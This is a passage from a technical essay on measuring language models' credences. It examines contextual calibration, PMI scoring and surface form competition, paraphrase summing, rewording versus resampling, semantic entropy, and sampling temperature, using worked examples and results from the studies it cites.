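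The offset also depended on the order of the demonstrations. When the demonstrations alternated between the labels "ancient" and "modern", three of the five models answered "ancient" at least 93% of the time. When all the "ancient" demonstrations came first, every model answered "modern" at least 83% of the time. A latent credence about a film review is very unlikely to depend on this order, so the part of the offset that changed with it is plausibly error.

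### The uniform target

If the offset $b$ is constant, the model's answers show how far apart its credences on different questions are in log-odds, but not the credences themselves. Adding 0.3 to every $\theta_i$ and subtracting 0.3 from $b$ leaves every answer unchanged, so no set of answers to a single prompt can determine $b$. In the earlier example, the two reviews are 0.42 apart in log-odds both before and after the correction, so this difference can't show whether the model's credences are 0.65 and 0.55 or 0.53 and 0.43. Contextual calibration settles this by stipulating that the credence for a content-free input is the same for every answer, which *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies as an assumption of the method.

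The assumption can erase a real prior belief. Suppose a model has learned that one patient in ten has a certain illness, so it assigns a probability of 0.10 to a patient it knows nothing about. It then reads that the patient has a symptom four times as likely in people with the illness as in people without it. By Bayes' rule, the probability should rise to 0.31. If the researcher divides by the content-free probabilities and renormalizes, the result is 0.80, which would be correct only if half of all patients had the illness.

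The three biases that Zhao and colleagues identified differ in how defensible they are as beliefs. Recency bias is hard to defend if the demonstrations are in random order. A preference for common words is also unrelated to the truth of an answer, and other methods address it by dividing by the answer's prior probability. But majority-label bias might be partly sensible. If three of four demonstrations are positive, a reader with no other information could reasonably expect the next review to be positive. A reader who initially considered every share of positive reviews equally likely would give this a probability of 2/3. A model that assigns 0.67 to "positive" for the input "N/A" after such a prompt may have made a sound inference, and contextual calibration would remove it.

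Domain-label bias raises the same difficulty. Tweets full of hostile words may be more likely than other tweets to be hateful, so the 0.95 probability of hate that GPT-J gave to random words from the dataset could partly reflect a reasonable association. That probability was misleading for this dataset, where about half the tweets were neutral. Fei and colleagues suggest that one cause of the bias may be test examples that look hateful but are not.

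The problem doesn't show up on balanced datasets because they match the uniform target. In *AnyJev Technical Report*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the corrections to a benchmark whose yes-or-no questions often had one answer much more frequently than the other. Always giving the more common answer to each question would have scored 73.6%. Qwen3.5-9B scored 81.4% when its answers were averaged over different orders of the options. Adding the batch correction at full strength lowered this to 70.7%, and adding the content-free correction instead lowered it to 60.7%. On the benchmark as a whole, the content-free correction also tripled the expected calibration error, from 0.049 to 0.148.

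Accuracy can show that a threshold suits a dataset, but the best threshold depends on how often each answer is right in that dataset. If a researcher changes the mix of questions, the best threshold changes, even though the model and its answers to each question stay the same. Choosing the threshold by accuracy is a simple form of recalibration on known outcomes, and it does not show which threshold, if any, matches the model's own credences.

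## Can the wording of an answer be separated from the evidence for it?

Contextual calibration suits tasks where every question has the same possible answers, such as "Positive" and "Negative". Many multiple-choice tests have different options for each question, and researchers often score an option by the probability that the model writes it out in full. That probability depends on how the option is worded as well as on whether it is right.

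*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning: "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may put most of its probability on baths but spread it over "bathtub", "a bathtub" and other phrases that are not among the options. That leaves little for the rarer phrase "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can get a higher probability. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition, because different strings with the same meaning compete for a fixed total of probability. In another example, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous country in North America, but gives "U.S. of A." a lower one.

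### Dividing by the answer's usual probability

Their remedy is to score each option by how much the question raises its probability. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is

$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)} = \log\frac{P(x \mid y)}{P(x)}$$

where $P(y)$ is the probability of the answer without the question. PMI is positive if the question makes the answer more likely and zero if it makes no difference. Linguists used it long before today's large language models existed. As *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) recounts, Church and Hanks (1990) used it to find words that occur together more often than chance would predict, such as "drink" and "coffee".

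Holtzman and colleagues found that a model's estimates of $P(y)$, an answer's probability without any context, vary widely. They therefore use domain-conditional PMI, which replaces $P(y)$ with the answer's probability after a short string typical of the task, such as "? the answer is:" for CommonsenseQA. Dividing by this probability resembles contextual calibration, but it also works when the options change from question to question.

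Here is an example with invented probabilities.

| Option | Probability after "? the answer is:" | Probability after the question | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whirlpool bath | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| Puddle | 0.30 | 0.33 | 1.1 | 0.10 |

"Puddle" is about eight times as probable as "whirlpool bath" after the question. But the question doubles the probability of "whirlpool bath" and raises that of "puddle" by only a tenth, so PMI selects "whirlpool bath".

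To see why the division can remove the effect of wording, let $M_x$ be the total probability of every phrase that means "a bath" after the question, and $M_0$ the same total without the question. If "whirlpool bath" always receives a share $s$ of that total, then

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)} = \frac{s\,M_x}{s\,M_0} = \frac{M_x}{M_0}$$

A phrase's share of its meaning's probability cancels in PMI, so a rare phrase is at no disadvantage, but the result is still not $M_x$, the probability of the meaning. Suppose that "whirlpool bath" gets 10% of the probability of a bath, and that "puddle" is the only way to say puddle. The probability of a bath then rises from 0.20 to 0.40, above the puddle's 0.33. If the share is 20%, the probability of a bath rises only from 0.10 to 0.20, and the puddle is the likelier answer. The ratio is 2.0 either way, so PMI selects the bath in both cases.

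The cancellation also requires that the question not change a wording's share of its meaning's probability. A question in formal language could make formal wordings more likely without making their meaning any more likely.

### Gains and losses on GPT-3

Holtzman and colleagues compared scoring methods on 16 test sets, without demonstrations. For the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, domain-conditional PMI was best or joint best on 10 of them. The table shows accuracy on six of the sets for domain-conditional PMI, plain probability, and the average log-probability per token, which keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they are long.

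| Accuracy (%) | Plain probability | Average per token | Domain-conditional PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

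The losses probably come from answers whose text is itself evidence of whether they are right. HellaSwag's wrong endings are machine-written, and Holtzman and colleagues found many of them odd enough for a person to spot without the passage. On ARC-Easy, they found that many right answers are stock phrases, such as a standard sentence about how clouds form. In both tests, an answer's probability without its question helps indicate whether it is right, and PMI removes this evidence by dividing by that probability.

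### Turning the question round

Holtzman and colleagues also tried to remove the competition between wordings altogether. Each COPA item asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event. One begins "The bar closed because" and offers "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" the higher probability, although bars usually close at a fixed time.

COPA Flipped reverses the items in COPA. The prompt is "It was crowded so" or "It was 3 AM so", and the score is the probability of "the bar closed" after each. Since the scored text is the same for both options, neither can lose because of its wording. In the original version, changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowered the answer's log-probability from about −16 to about −20, making it roughly 55 times less likely. In the flipped version, the same change left the score at about −12.

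On COPA Flipped, plain probability, the average per token and PMI had exactly the same accuracy for every model. This tie was guaranteed, because the methods score the same text for each option, and dividing those scores by the same number cannot change which option wins. Holtzman and colleagues nevertheless conclude from it that surface form competition is the main reason the other methods usually lag behind PMI.

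A more informative test is whether plain probability becomes more accurate without the competition. Averaged over the eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, its accuracy was 71.9% on the original COPA and 72.7% on the flipped version, while PMI scored 74.8% on the original. Removing the competition therefore raised average accuracy by only about a quarter as much as PMI did. For the largest model, flipping lowered the accuracy of plain probability from 85.2% to 83.6%. The flipped wording may itself have lowered accuracy somewhat. Holtzman and colleagues note that "so" and "because" are not perfect inverses and that the original phrasing is more natural.

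### Adding up paraphrases

A more direct way to estimate the probability of a meaning is to add up the probabilities of the phrases that express it. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) does this with up to five paraphrases of each option, made by translating it into German and back. In one example, a story about someone who practised for months before a driving test, the correct description is "devoted". The model gave that word a probability of only 0.04, but "dedicated" got 0.94, "dedication" 0.39 and "commitment" 0.11. These add up to 1.48, so they can't all be probabilities of different answers to one prompt. Perhaps each was rescaled separately against the other options.

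Summing brought small gains in a question-answering model with 3 billion parameters that had already been trained further to improve its calibration. On a varied group of multiple-choice tests, it lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.057 to 0.051 and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 76.7% against 76.9%. On a harder test, it lowered the ECE from 0.144 to 0.122, while temperature scaling lowered it to 0.075. Summing helped mainly on short questions.

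*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* uses Claude to write the paraphrases and compares three ways of combining them. The table shows the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on English text, with up to six wordings per option.

| Accuracy (%) | Original wording | Most probable wording | Sum of probabilities | Mean of log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 54.4 | 56.7 | 57.3 | 52.3 |
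| HellaSwag | 54.6 | 51.6 | 51.5 | 48.0 |

Summing the probabilities of an option's wordings and using only the most probable wording give similar results, probably because one wording usually has most of the probability. Averaging the log-probabilities does worst, since a single awkward paraphrase can lower a correct option's score.

The paraphrases don't always help, because they can raise the scores of wrong options too. For a smaller English model on ARC-Easy, they raised the scores of wrong options more than those of right ones, which suggests that some wrong options had scored low because of their clumsy phrasing. In the paper, replacing only the right answers with their most probable paraphrases raised accuracy on ARC by 8 to 14 points, while replacing only the wrong answers lowered it by 12 to 13 points.

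For estimating a credence, summing over paraphrases has an advantage over PMI because it keeps the probability the model gives a meaning before it is given the question. But the list of paraphrases is never complete, and it may include phrases that mean something slightly different, as "commitment" does in the driving-test example.

### When competition cannot change the answer

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a way to limit the effect of competition without listing paraphrases. Any probability that other wordings have taken from the options must lie outside the options. If the listed options have a total probability of $T$, competition can't change the model's choice when

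$$1 - T < P(\text{top option}) - P(\text{second option})$$

In the paper's example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for all other answers. Even if all of that belonged to other words for a puddle, the total for a puddle would be only 0.45.

Listing the options in the prompt makes this condition easier to meet. For models trained to follow instructions, two demonstrations with listed options were enough to rule out any effect of competition on at least 95% of questions in all three tests. But a higher total did not reliably come with higher accuracy. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the correlation between the total and accuracy across prompts was −0.84 for two models trained only to predict text, but 1.00 for FLAN-T5 and 0.98 for text-davinci-003, both of which had further training.

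Wiegreffe and colleagues also measured the effect of each part of the prompt on MMLU, without demonstrations. Showing the options but not the question raised the total probability the model gave them from about 0% to 67% on average, while accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. Adding the question raised the total by about 3 points and accuracy by about 12. So the model gets the wordings to use mostly from the list of options, and most of its evidence about which is right from the question.

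PMI always improved accuracy when the prompt did not show the answer options. When the prompt did show them, PMI usually lowered the accuracy of the strongest models, which did best in that setting. Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend normalised scores without listed options for models trained only to predict text, and lettered options without normalisation for instruction-tuned models.

### How researchers score answers now

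Comparing the probabilities of the option letters is among the most common methods, according to *Mind the Gap* (2025). Each option is then a single token, so an answer's probability is no longer split among paraphrases, although models can be biased towards particular letters. The first token also does not always show which option the model chose, as *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) points out. A model may begin with "I believe the answer is" or with "A" as an article. Other researchers let the model answer freely and have a second model identify its choice, which gives an answer but no probability for it.

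Researchers still score the full text of answers when they test models that have not yet had instruction training, and the choice of normalisation often depends on the test. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses PMI for ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, but divides the log-probability by the number of characters for ARC-Easy, HellaSwag and MMLU. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, shows why the choice varies. In its comparison, PMI was the most accurate method for two-thirds of the models on one test and for none on another.

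Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared scoring methods on 26 models with 2 billion parameters and three with 7 to 9 billion. One criterion was how clearly a method's scores stand out from chance. Among setups that differed only in the normalisation, PMI did better in 66% of comparisons for the small models but 17% for the larger ones. Dividing by the number of characters was the better choice overall. Because they tested only three larger models, they regard the difference between sizes as only suggestive.

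The choice of scoring rule also affects individual answers. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), three scoring rules agreed on the chosen option only 58% to 63% of the time. A researcher estimating a model's credence in each option could therefore get a different ranking from each rule.

### Evidence needs a prior

Bayes' rule shows what the ratio in PMI measures. Rearranged, it states that

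$$P(y \mid x) = P(y) \times \frac{P(x \mid y)}{P(x)}$$

The last factor, the PMI ratio, is the amount by which the question multiplies the answer's prior probability, so it measures how strongly the question supports that answer. A very improbable answer can have a high ratio. An option that rises from 0.0001 to 0.0004 has a ratio of 4, which is higher than the ratio of either option in the bath example.

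To turn the ratios into probabilities over the listed options, a researcher must supply a prior $\pi(y)$ for each option, multiply it by the ratio $r(y)$, and rescale:

$$p(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,r(y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y')\,r(y')}$$

Rescaling the ratios to sum to 1 gives every option the same prior. Ratios of 2.0 for the bath and 1.1 for the other option give the bath a probability of 0.65.

Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, explicitly assume a uniform prior over labels and score each label by the probability of the text given that label. They tested GPT-2 on 11 classification datasets with a few demonstrations. The best version of their method was 3.1 points more accurate on average than the best version that predicts the label from the text, and 7.2 points more accurate in the worst case. As with contextual calibration,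 these gains do not show that the model itself has a uniform prior.

*What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) gives an example of how much the prior can matter. The question is "Who barks?", the options are "dog" and "cat", and the only words in the language are "dog", "puppy" and "cat". Their probabilities are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 before the question and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 after it. "Cat" is still more probable than "dog" after the question, but the ratio of the later probability to the earlier one is 1.5 for "dog" and 0.67 for "cat".

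| Scoring method | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale the probabilities of the two options | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Add the probability of "puppy" to that of "dog" | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Rescale the ratios, which assumes a uniform prior | 0.69 | 0.31 |

Plain probability picks the wrong animal because of surface form competition. The ratios pick the right one, but 0.69 is too high an estimate of this model's credence. The model gives dogs of any age a probability of 0.60, having started with 0.40 for dogs and 0.60 for cats. Multiplying the ratios by these priors gives exactly 0.60 and 0.40. But finding the 0.40 prior requires adding the prior probabilities of "dog" and "puppy", and PMI was meant to make such sums unnecessary.

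*PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026) restates an earlier proof that, for lists built in a certain way, the rescaled ratio is exactly the probability that a given item is the true answer. Someone draws a true answer, puts it at a random position in the list, and fills the other positions with answers drawn according to how common they are in general. Common answers then gain no advantage, because they also turn up more often as wrong options. Exam writers don't choose wrong options this way. The rescaled ratio also depends on the other items in the list, so adding a third option with a ratio of 2.0 to the bath example would lower the probability of the bath from 0.65 to 0.39.

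Woodrow and Piech also asked language models to state the two probabilities in PMI directly, and compared the results with human data. In one dataset, 94% of people given the word "shove" replied "push", which made up only 0.05% of replies to all words. On two of the three datasets, the main obstacle was estimating how common each answer was overall. This prior is specific to each dataset, so the frequency of "push" in ordinary English is a poor guide to how often people say it in a word-association experiment.

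## Is rewording a question more informative than asking it again?

A language model's answers to reworded versions of a question can differ for two reasons. The wordings may lead to different probabilities, and because models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, even the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A researcher who sends ten wordings once each can't tell how much of the variation comes from each source. *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of how small changes to a prompt affect accuracy, treats its estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound because the estimate includes some run-to-run variation.

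### Asking the same question again

If the answer is a single token, such as "Yes" or "No", asking again adds no information beyond the model's output probabilities. As Keeling and Street note, the answer frequencies converge on those probabilities. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.73, 16 samples estimate this number with a standard error of 0.11, and reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 2,000 samples. Resampling is useful only if the provider hides the probabilities.

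Repeated runs do more when a model reasons before it answers. The probability of a final answer $a$ is then a sum over every reasoning text $r$ that the model might write:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

Suppose that on prompt $x$ a model takes one approach 60% of the time and then answers "Yes" with probability 0.95. The other 40% of the time, it takes another approach and answers "Yes" with probability 0.30. Its overall probability of "Yes" is 0.69, but the output layer gives either 0.95 or 0.30 on any single run. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* reports that the beliefs inferred from a model's answers change meaningfully as it reasons.

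In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), Del, Kängsepp and colleagues ran three open reasoning models repeatedly on 17 sets of questions. They measured confidence as the number the model stated, the share of runs that gave the most common answer, and the mean of the two. The table shows the AUROC of each measure.

| Subject | Stated, 1 run | Stated, 8 runs | Agreement, 8 runs | Both, 2 runs |
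|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Two runs with both measures did better than eight runs with either one alone. Del and colleagues did not reword the questions, so their results show that asking again helps a reasoning model but not whether rewording would help more. They did have a second pass assess confidence from the same reasoning texts under three different instructions, and the AUROC in mathematics ranged from 0.676 to 0.738.

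### Agreement in meaning

With free-text answers, a researcher must also decide which answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2022, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. Typically, a separate model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If group $c$ holds a share $p_c$ of the answers, the semantic entropy is

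$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose a researcher asks a model ten times who succeeded Arthur Balfour as British prime minister. Seven answers name Henry Campbell-Bannerman, two name Asquith and one names Churchill. The semantic entropy is 0.80, where 0 means all ten agree and 2.30 means all ten differ. If the grouping wrongly separates four answers of "Campbell-Bannerman" from three of "Sir Henry", the entropy rises to 1.28. Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, group answers by the distance between vectors that represent their meanings, which makes the groups easier to inspect. They tuned the grouping thresholds separately for each model and dataset.

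Semantic entropy is zero when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, as *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* A small Qwen model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, although its internal state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

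Identical answers may also be a product of training. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it chose A in all 200 calls. When asked to describe the distribution in a single call, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. In the OLMo-2 model family, the gap between requested and actual frequencies grew at every stage of training after the initial training on text prediction. These tests involved random choices rather than facts, so they do not measure credence, but they show that the frequency of an answer can differ greatly from a probability that the same model can state.

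### Splitting the variation

The law of total variance separates the two sources. Let $Y$ be 1 if a sampled answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no", and let $p_k$ be the probability of "yes" under wording $k$. For a wording drawn at random,

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_k\big[p_k(1-p_k)\big]}_{\text{within wordings}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_k(p_k)}_{\text{between wordings}}$$

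The three wordings of the Canberra question give probabilities of 0.62, 0.74 and 0.81, and the total variance is 0.200. Of this, 0.194 is within wordings and 0.006 is between them, so only 3% of the variance comes from the wording.

If the model has a latent credence, variation between its answers to the same wording need not be error. For example, a model with a credence of 0.72 could answer "yes" 72% of the time. Variation between wordings is the error that pooling is supposed to remove.

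Many papers call the first part aleatoric uncertainty (irreducible randomness) and the second part epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge). These labels are misleading here, because a model that hasn't learned who succeeded Balfour may give varied answers to a single wording, and more training could fix that. Liang and colleagues note that the classical version of this split concerns uncertainty about a model's parameters, which is hard to estimate for large language models, and that several researchers have criticised applying it to them.

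The split also shows how to spend a fixed number of queries. If a researcher draws $N$ wordings at random and samples $M$ answers to each, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{V_{\text{between}}}{N} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{NM}$$

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this formula for another quantity averaged over prompts and responses. The second term depends only on the total number of queries, $NM$. For a fixed total, the first term is smallest when every query has a new wording. With the variances from the Canberra example and 12 queries, the standard error is 0.149 for one wording asked 12 times and 0.129 for 12 wordings asked once each. If one wording were asked more and more times, the standard error would approach 0.078, not zero.

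Rewording is therefore the better way to estimate the average over wordings, but that doesn't show that the average is more useful or that it is the model's credence.

### Six wordings against six repeats

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox and colleagues compared different ways of dividing a fixed number of queries. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and ran each experiment five times. They turned the sampled answers to each question into vectors and used the vectors' total variance as a measure of the model's uncertainty. The table shows how well this measure separated GPT-3.5's right answers from its wrong ones.

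| Queries | Wordings × answers to each | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 × 6 | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| 6 | 2 × 3 | 0.829 | 0.682 |
| 6 | 3 × 2 | 0.843 | 0.689 |
| 6 | 6 × 1 | 0.849 | 0.696 |
| 12 | 1 × 12 | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| 12 | 4 × 3 | 0.874 | 0.711 |
| 12 | 6 × 2 | 0.864 | 0.720 |

On TriviaQA, asking six wordings once each did better than asking one wording 12 times. On Natural Questions, the two methods did about equally well. The paper calls these results improvements in calibration, but AUROC measures only ranking. The variance of a set of vectors isn't a probability, so it can't be calibrated in the statistical sense until it is converted to one.

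Rewording helped Llama 2 Chat more than Llama 2 Base. With 12 queries per question on TriviaQA, going from one wording to six raised the AUROC of the base model, which was trained only to predict text, from 0.875 to 0.881. It raised the AUROC of the chat model, which was further trained on human feedback, from 0.792 to 0.836, closing about half of the gap between the two.

Cox and colleagues conclude that this further training may tie a model's answers to the particular words of a question. Another possible explanation, suggested by Jang and colleagues' results, is that the chat model's repeated answers are too uniform, so anything that makes them vary could improve the ranking.

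### The prompt-sensitivity ratio

Cox and colleagues also propose a ratio to measure how much of a model's uncertainty comes from wording. If $U_e$ is the variance between wordings and $U_t$ is the total variance, the ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{U_e + \epsilon}{U_t + 2\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is 0.0001 and prevents division by zero. The ratio is not zero when wording has no effect, because the average of $n$ sampled answers still varies by chance, with a variance $1/n$ times that of a single answer. The baseline is therefore about $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of answers to each wording.

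On TriviaQA, with two wordings and six answers to each, the baseline is 16.7%, and the ratio was 34.0% for Llama 2 Base and 38.0% for Llama 2 Chat. With six wordings and two answers to each, the baseline is 50%, and the ratios were 52.8% and 53.5%. Cox and colleagues read the chat model's higher ratios as evidence that it is more sensitive to wording.

However, much of the excess over the baseline could come from $\epsilon$. If all 12 answers to a question are the same, both variances are zero and the ratio is $\epsilon/2\epsilon$, or 50%, even though the wording changed nothing. If the researchers averaged the ratio over questions, they would get the reported results with two wordings, 34% for the base model and 38% for the chat model, even if wording never had any effect, as long as 52% of questions got 12 identical answers from the base model and 64% did from the chat model. This would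 also explain why the excess nearly vanishes when the baseline is 50%. The AUROC results don't depend on $\epsilon$, so they are better evidence that the chat model gains more from rewording.

### Why a change of wording can reveal an error

Two equivalent questions have the same correct answer, so if a model's answers to them differ, at least one is wrong. A researcher can therefore detect some errors without knowing the truth. Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, prove a simple version of this for smooth functions. They move the input slightly in directions that leave the true function unchanged, and show that the variance of the model's output is approximately

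$$\sigma^2\,\lVert\nabla \hat f\rVert^2 \sin^2\theta$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the changes, $\nabla\hat f$ is the gradient of the model's function, and $\theta$ is the angle between this gradient and that of the true function. If the model's function depends on the same features of the input as the true function, $\theta$ is zero and so is the variance. But $\theta$ is also zero for a model whose output is always 5 too high. So rewording, like asking again, doesn't detect errors that are the same every time.

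Song and colleagues' method has ChatGPT write nine rewordings of each question, then has the model answer every version several times. It uses the similarities among the versions and among the answers to define a probability distribution over questions for each answer. The uncertainty score is an entropy calculated from these distributions, and it is high when similar questions lead to dissimilar answers.

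With GPT-3.5, the method's AUROC ranged from 0.695 to 0.788 across five question sets, compared with 0.518 to 0.679 for semantic entropy. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewording, because the two methods also score the answers differently. Using only one answer to each version of the question lowered the AUROC from 0.788 to 0.743 on TriviaQA and from 0.780 to 0.604 on MMLU. Repeated answers therefore added information even when the questions were reworded.

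Rewording can also remove variation that a researcher wants to keep. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) uses the spread of a model's answers to find ambiguous questions. The AUROC was 0.637 when a language model paraphrased the questions, compared with 0.708 for simpler changes that ignore meaning. Paraphrasing also lowered the measured uncertainty below its level with no rewording. A paraphrase of "Who won the World Cup?" might specify the men's tournament, and all the answers would then agree.

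Rewording a question reveals little variation in some models. In Dixon's tests, the model's probabilities stayed within a preset margin across paraphrases in 93.8% of cases in one condition and 100% in the other.

### What fixes the weights?

Cox and colleagues claim that averaging over wordings recovers the model's "true response distribution" for the meaning of a question. If a meaning $c$ has $m$ wordings $t_1, \dots, t_m$, and $Q(t_i)$ is the distribution of answers to wording $t_i$, they write

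$$Q(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} Q(t_i)$$

The argument for this uses a theorem from ergodic theory, the study of systems that eventually visit all their possible states. It represents the wordings as equal arcs of a circle and the choice of the next wording as a fixed rotation. In the long run, the rotation visits every arc equally often, so the average over its visits approaches the equally weighted average over the wordings. The weights are equal because the arcs were drawn with equal lengths, and the argument doesn't show that this average is the model's own view of the question.

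An equally weighted average also depends on what counts as a separate wording. Two wordings that give 0.62 and 0.81 average 0.715. If a researcher adds three trivial variants of the first, such as one without a question mark, and each gives 0.62, the average falls to 0.658.

One alternative is to weight each wording by the probability that the model gives it. By the law of total probability, the result is the model's probability of the answer given that one of these questions appears. If the Canberra wordings have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their pooled probability is 0.675 instead of 0.723. But a more common phrasing doesn't necessarily distort the credence less. The best estimate of a latent credence gives more weight to wordings that add less error, though researchers can't observe these errors directly.

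*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* treats wordings as exchangeable, meaning that no wording has special status in advance. This supports weighting the wordings in a chosen set equally, but it doesn't determine how many variants of each kind the set should include.

In practice, the weights depend on how the rewordings are produced. Xin and colleagues, for example, picked one of seven short instructions at random, had a model write a paraphrase at a temperature of 0.7, and rejected any paraphrase that did not end in a question mark. Different instructions would have given a different mix of wordings and possibly a different average.

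Keeling and Street object to reading a credence from one prompt because this arbitrarily privileges one of several equivalent wordings. They suggest that sampling over wordings might solve this, but say that it would need its own theoretical justification. If the sampled wordings are weighted equally, the estimate still depends on an arbitrary choice of which wordings to include.

### Temperature and top-p

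A user can also change how often a model gives each answer without changing the model or the prompt, mainly by adjusting temperature and top-p. Top-p sampling adds tokens from most to least likely until their total probability reaches $p$, then picks among them. The table shows the effect on the model from the earlier softmax example, whose logits for "Yes" and "No" are 2 and 1.

| Temperature | Top-p | Share of "Yes" answers |
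|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 84% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 100% |

Keeling and Street argue that a model's credences, if it has any, are encoded in its weights, so frequencies that depend on the user's sampling settings can't reliably reveal them. Published studies use different settings for different models. Cox and colleagues sampled GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 and the Llama models at 0.6. Del and colleagues followed the developers' recommendations, using a temperature and top-p of 1 for one model, and a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95 for the other two. The same rate of agreement therefore means different things for different models.

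Keeling and Street reply to their own argument by extending their defence of the training temperature to a top-p of 1, which leaves the learned probabilities unchanged. They accept that these settings avoid the distortion, but see no positive reason yet to think that the resulting frequencies indicate credences.

A temperature of 1 is special only because of how developers trained the model. If someone halved all the logits in a model's last layer, the altered model at a temperature of 1 would behave exactly like the original at a temperature of 2. In the theoretical setting of *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), changing the temperature is likewise equivalent to having a model with a different level of confidence at a temperature of 1.

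For a model trained only to predict text, this history is a reasonable basis for choosing a temperature of 1, although the model's output matches the training text imperfectly. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that an OLMo model's continuations were less varied than the training text. Raising the temperature to about 1.9 matched the text's overall variety but not its distribution.

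The case is weaker for chat models, because their later training rewards preferred answers rather than accurate prediction of text. In Jang and colleagues' tests, the gap between GPT-4o's top two logits was about 14 for some targets. Getting a 70/30 split from that gap would require a temperature of nearly 17, but users can set it no higher than 2.

Temperature also affects how certain a model appears to be about its mistakes. Using semantic entropy on Mistral models, *HACK* (2025) classed more wrong answers as certain at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tried temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2 and found that higher ones generally gave more varied answers but no consistent gain in AUROC. Cox and colleagues found that gains from changing the temperature came with lower accuracy, unlike gains from rewording.

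Song and colleagues treat sensitivity to temperature as a sign of a good uncertainty score. They count how often a score rises at every step as the temperature goes from 0.3 to 0.7, 1.0 and 1.4. On TriviaQA, their score rose this way for 19% of questions and semantic entropy for 4%. The test is sensible for checking whether a score tracks the randomness of a model's output. But a credence encoded in the weights would be the same at every temperature, so a perfect estimate of it would get 0% on this test.

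## Can one hidden number account for a model's answers to many prompts?

If a model has a latent credence for each question, that number should help predict its other answers and explain why its answers to different prompts rise and fall together from question to question. Psychologists developed statistical models for this kind of claim while trying to infer people's abilities from their test scores.

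### Factor models and item response models

Suppose a researcher asks a language model about many patients, using several prompts that all bear on whether the patient has kidney disease. Let $x_{ij}$ be the log-odds of the answer to prompt $j$ about patient $i$. The one-factor model is

$$x_{ij} = \mu_j + \lambda_j\theta_i + e_{ij}$$

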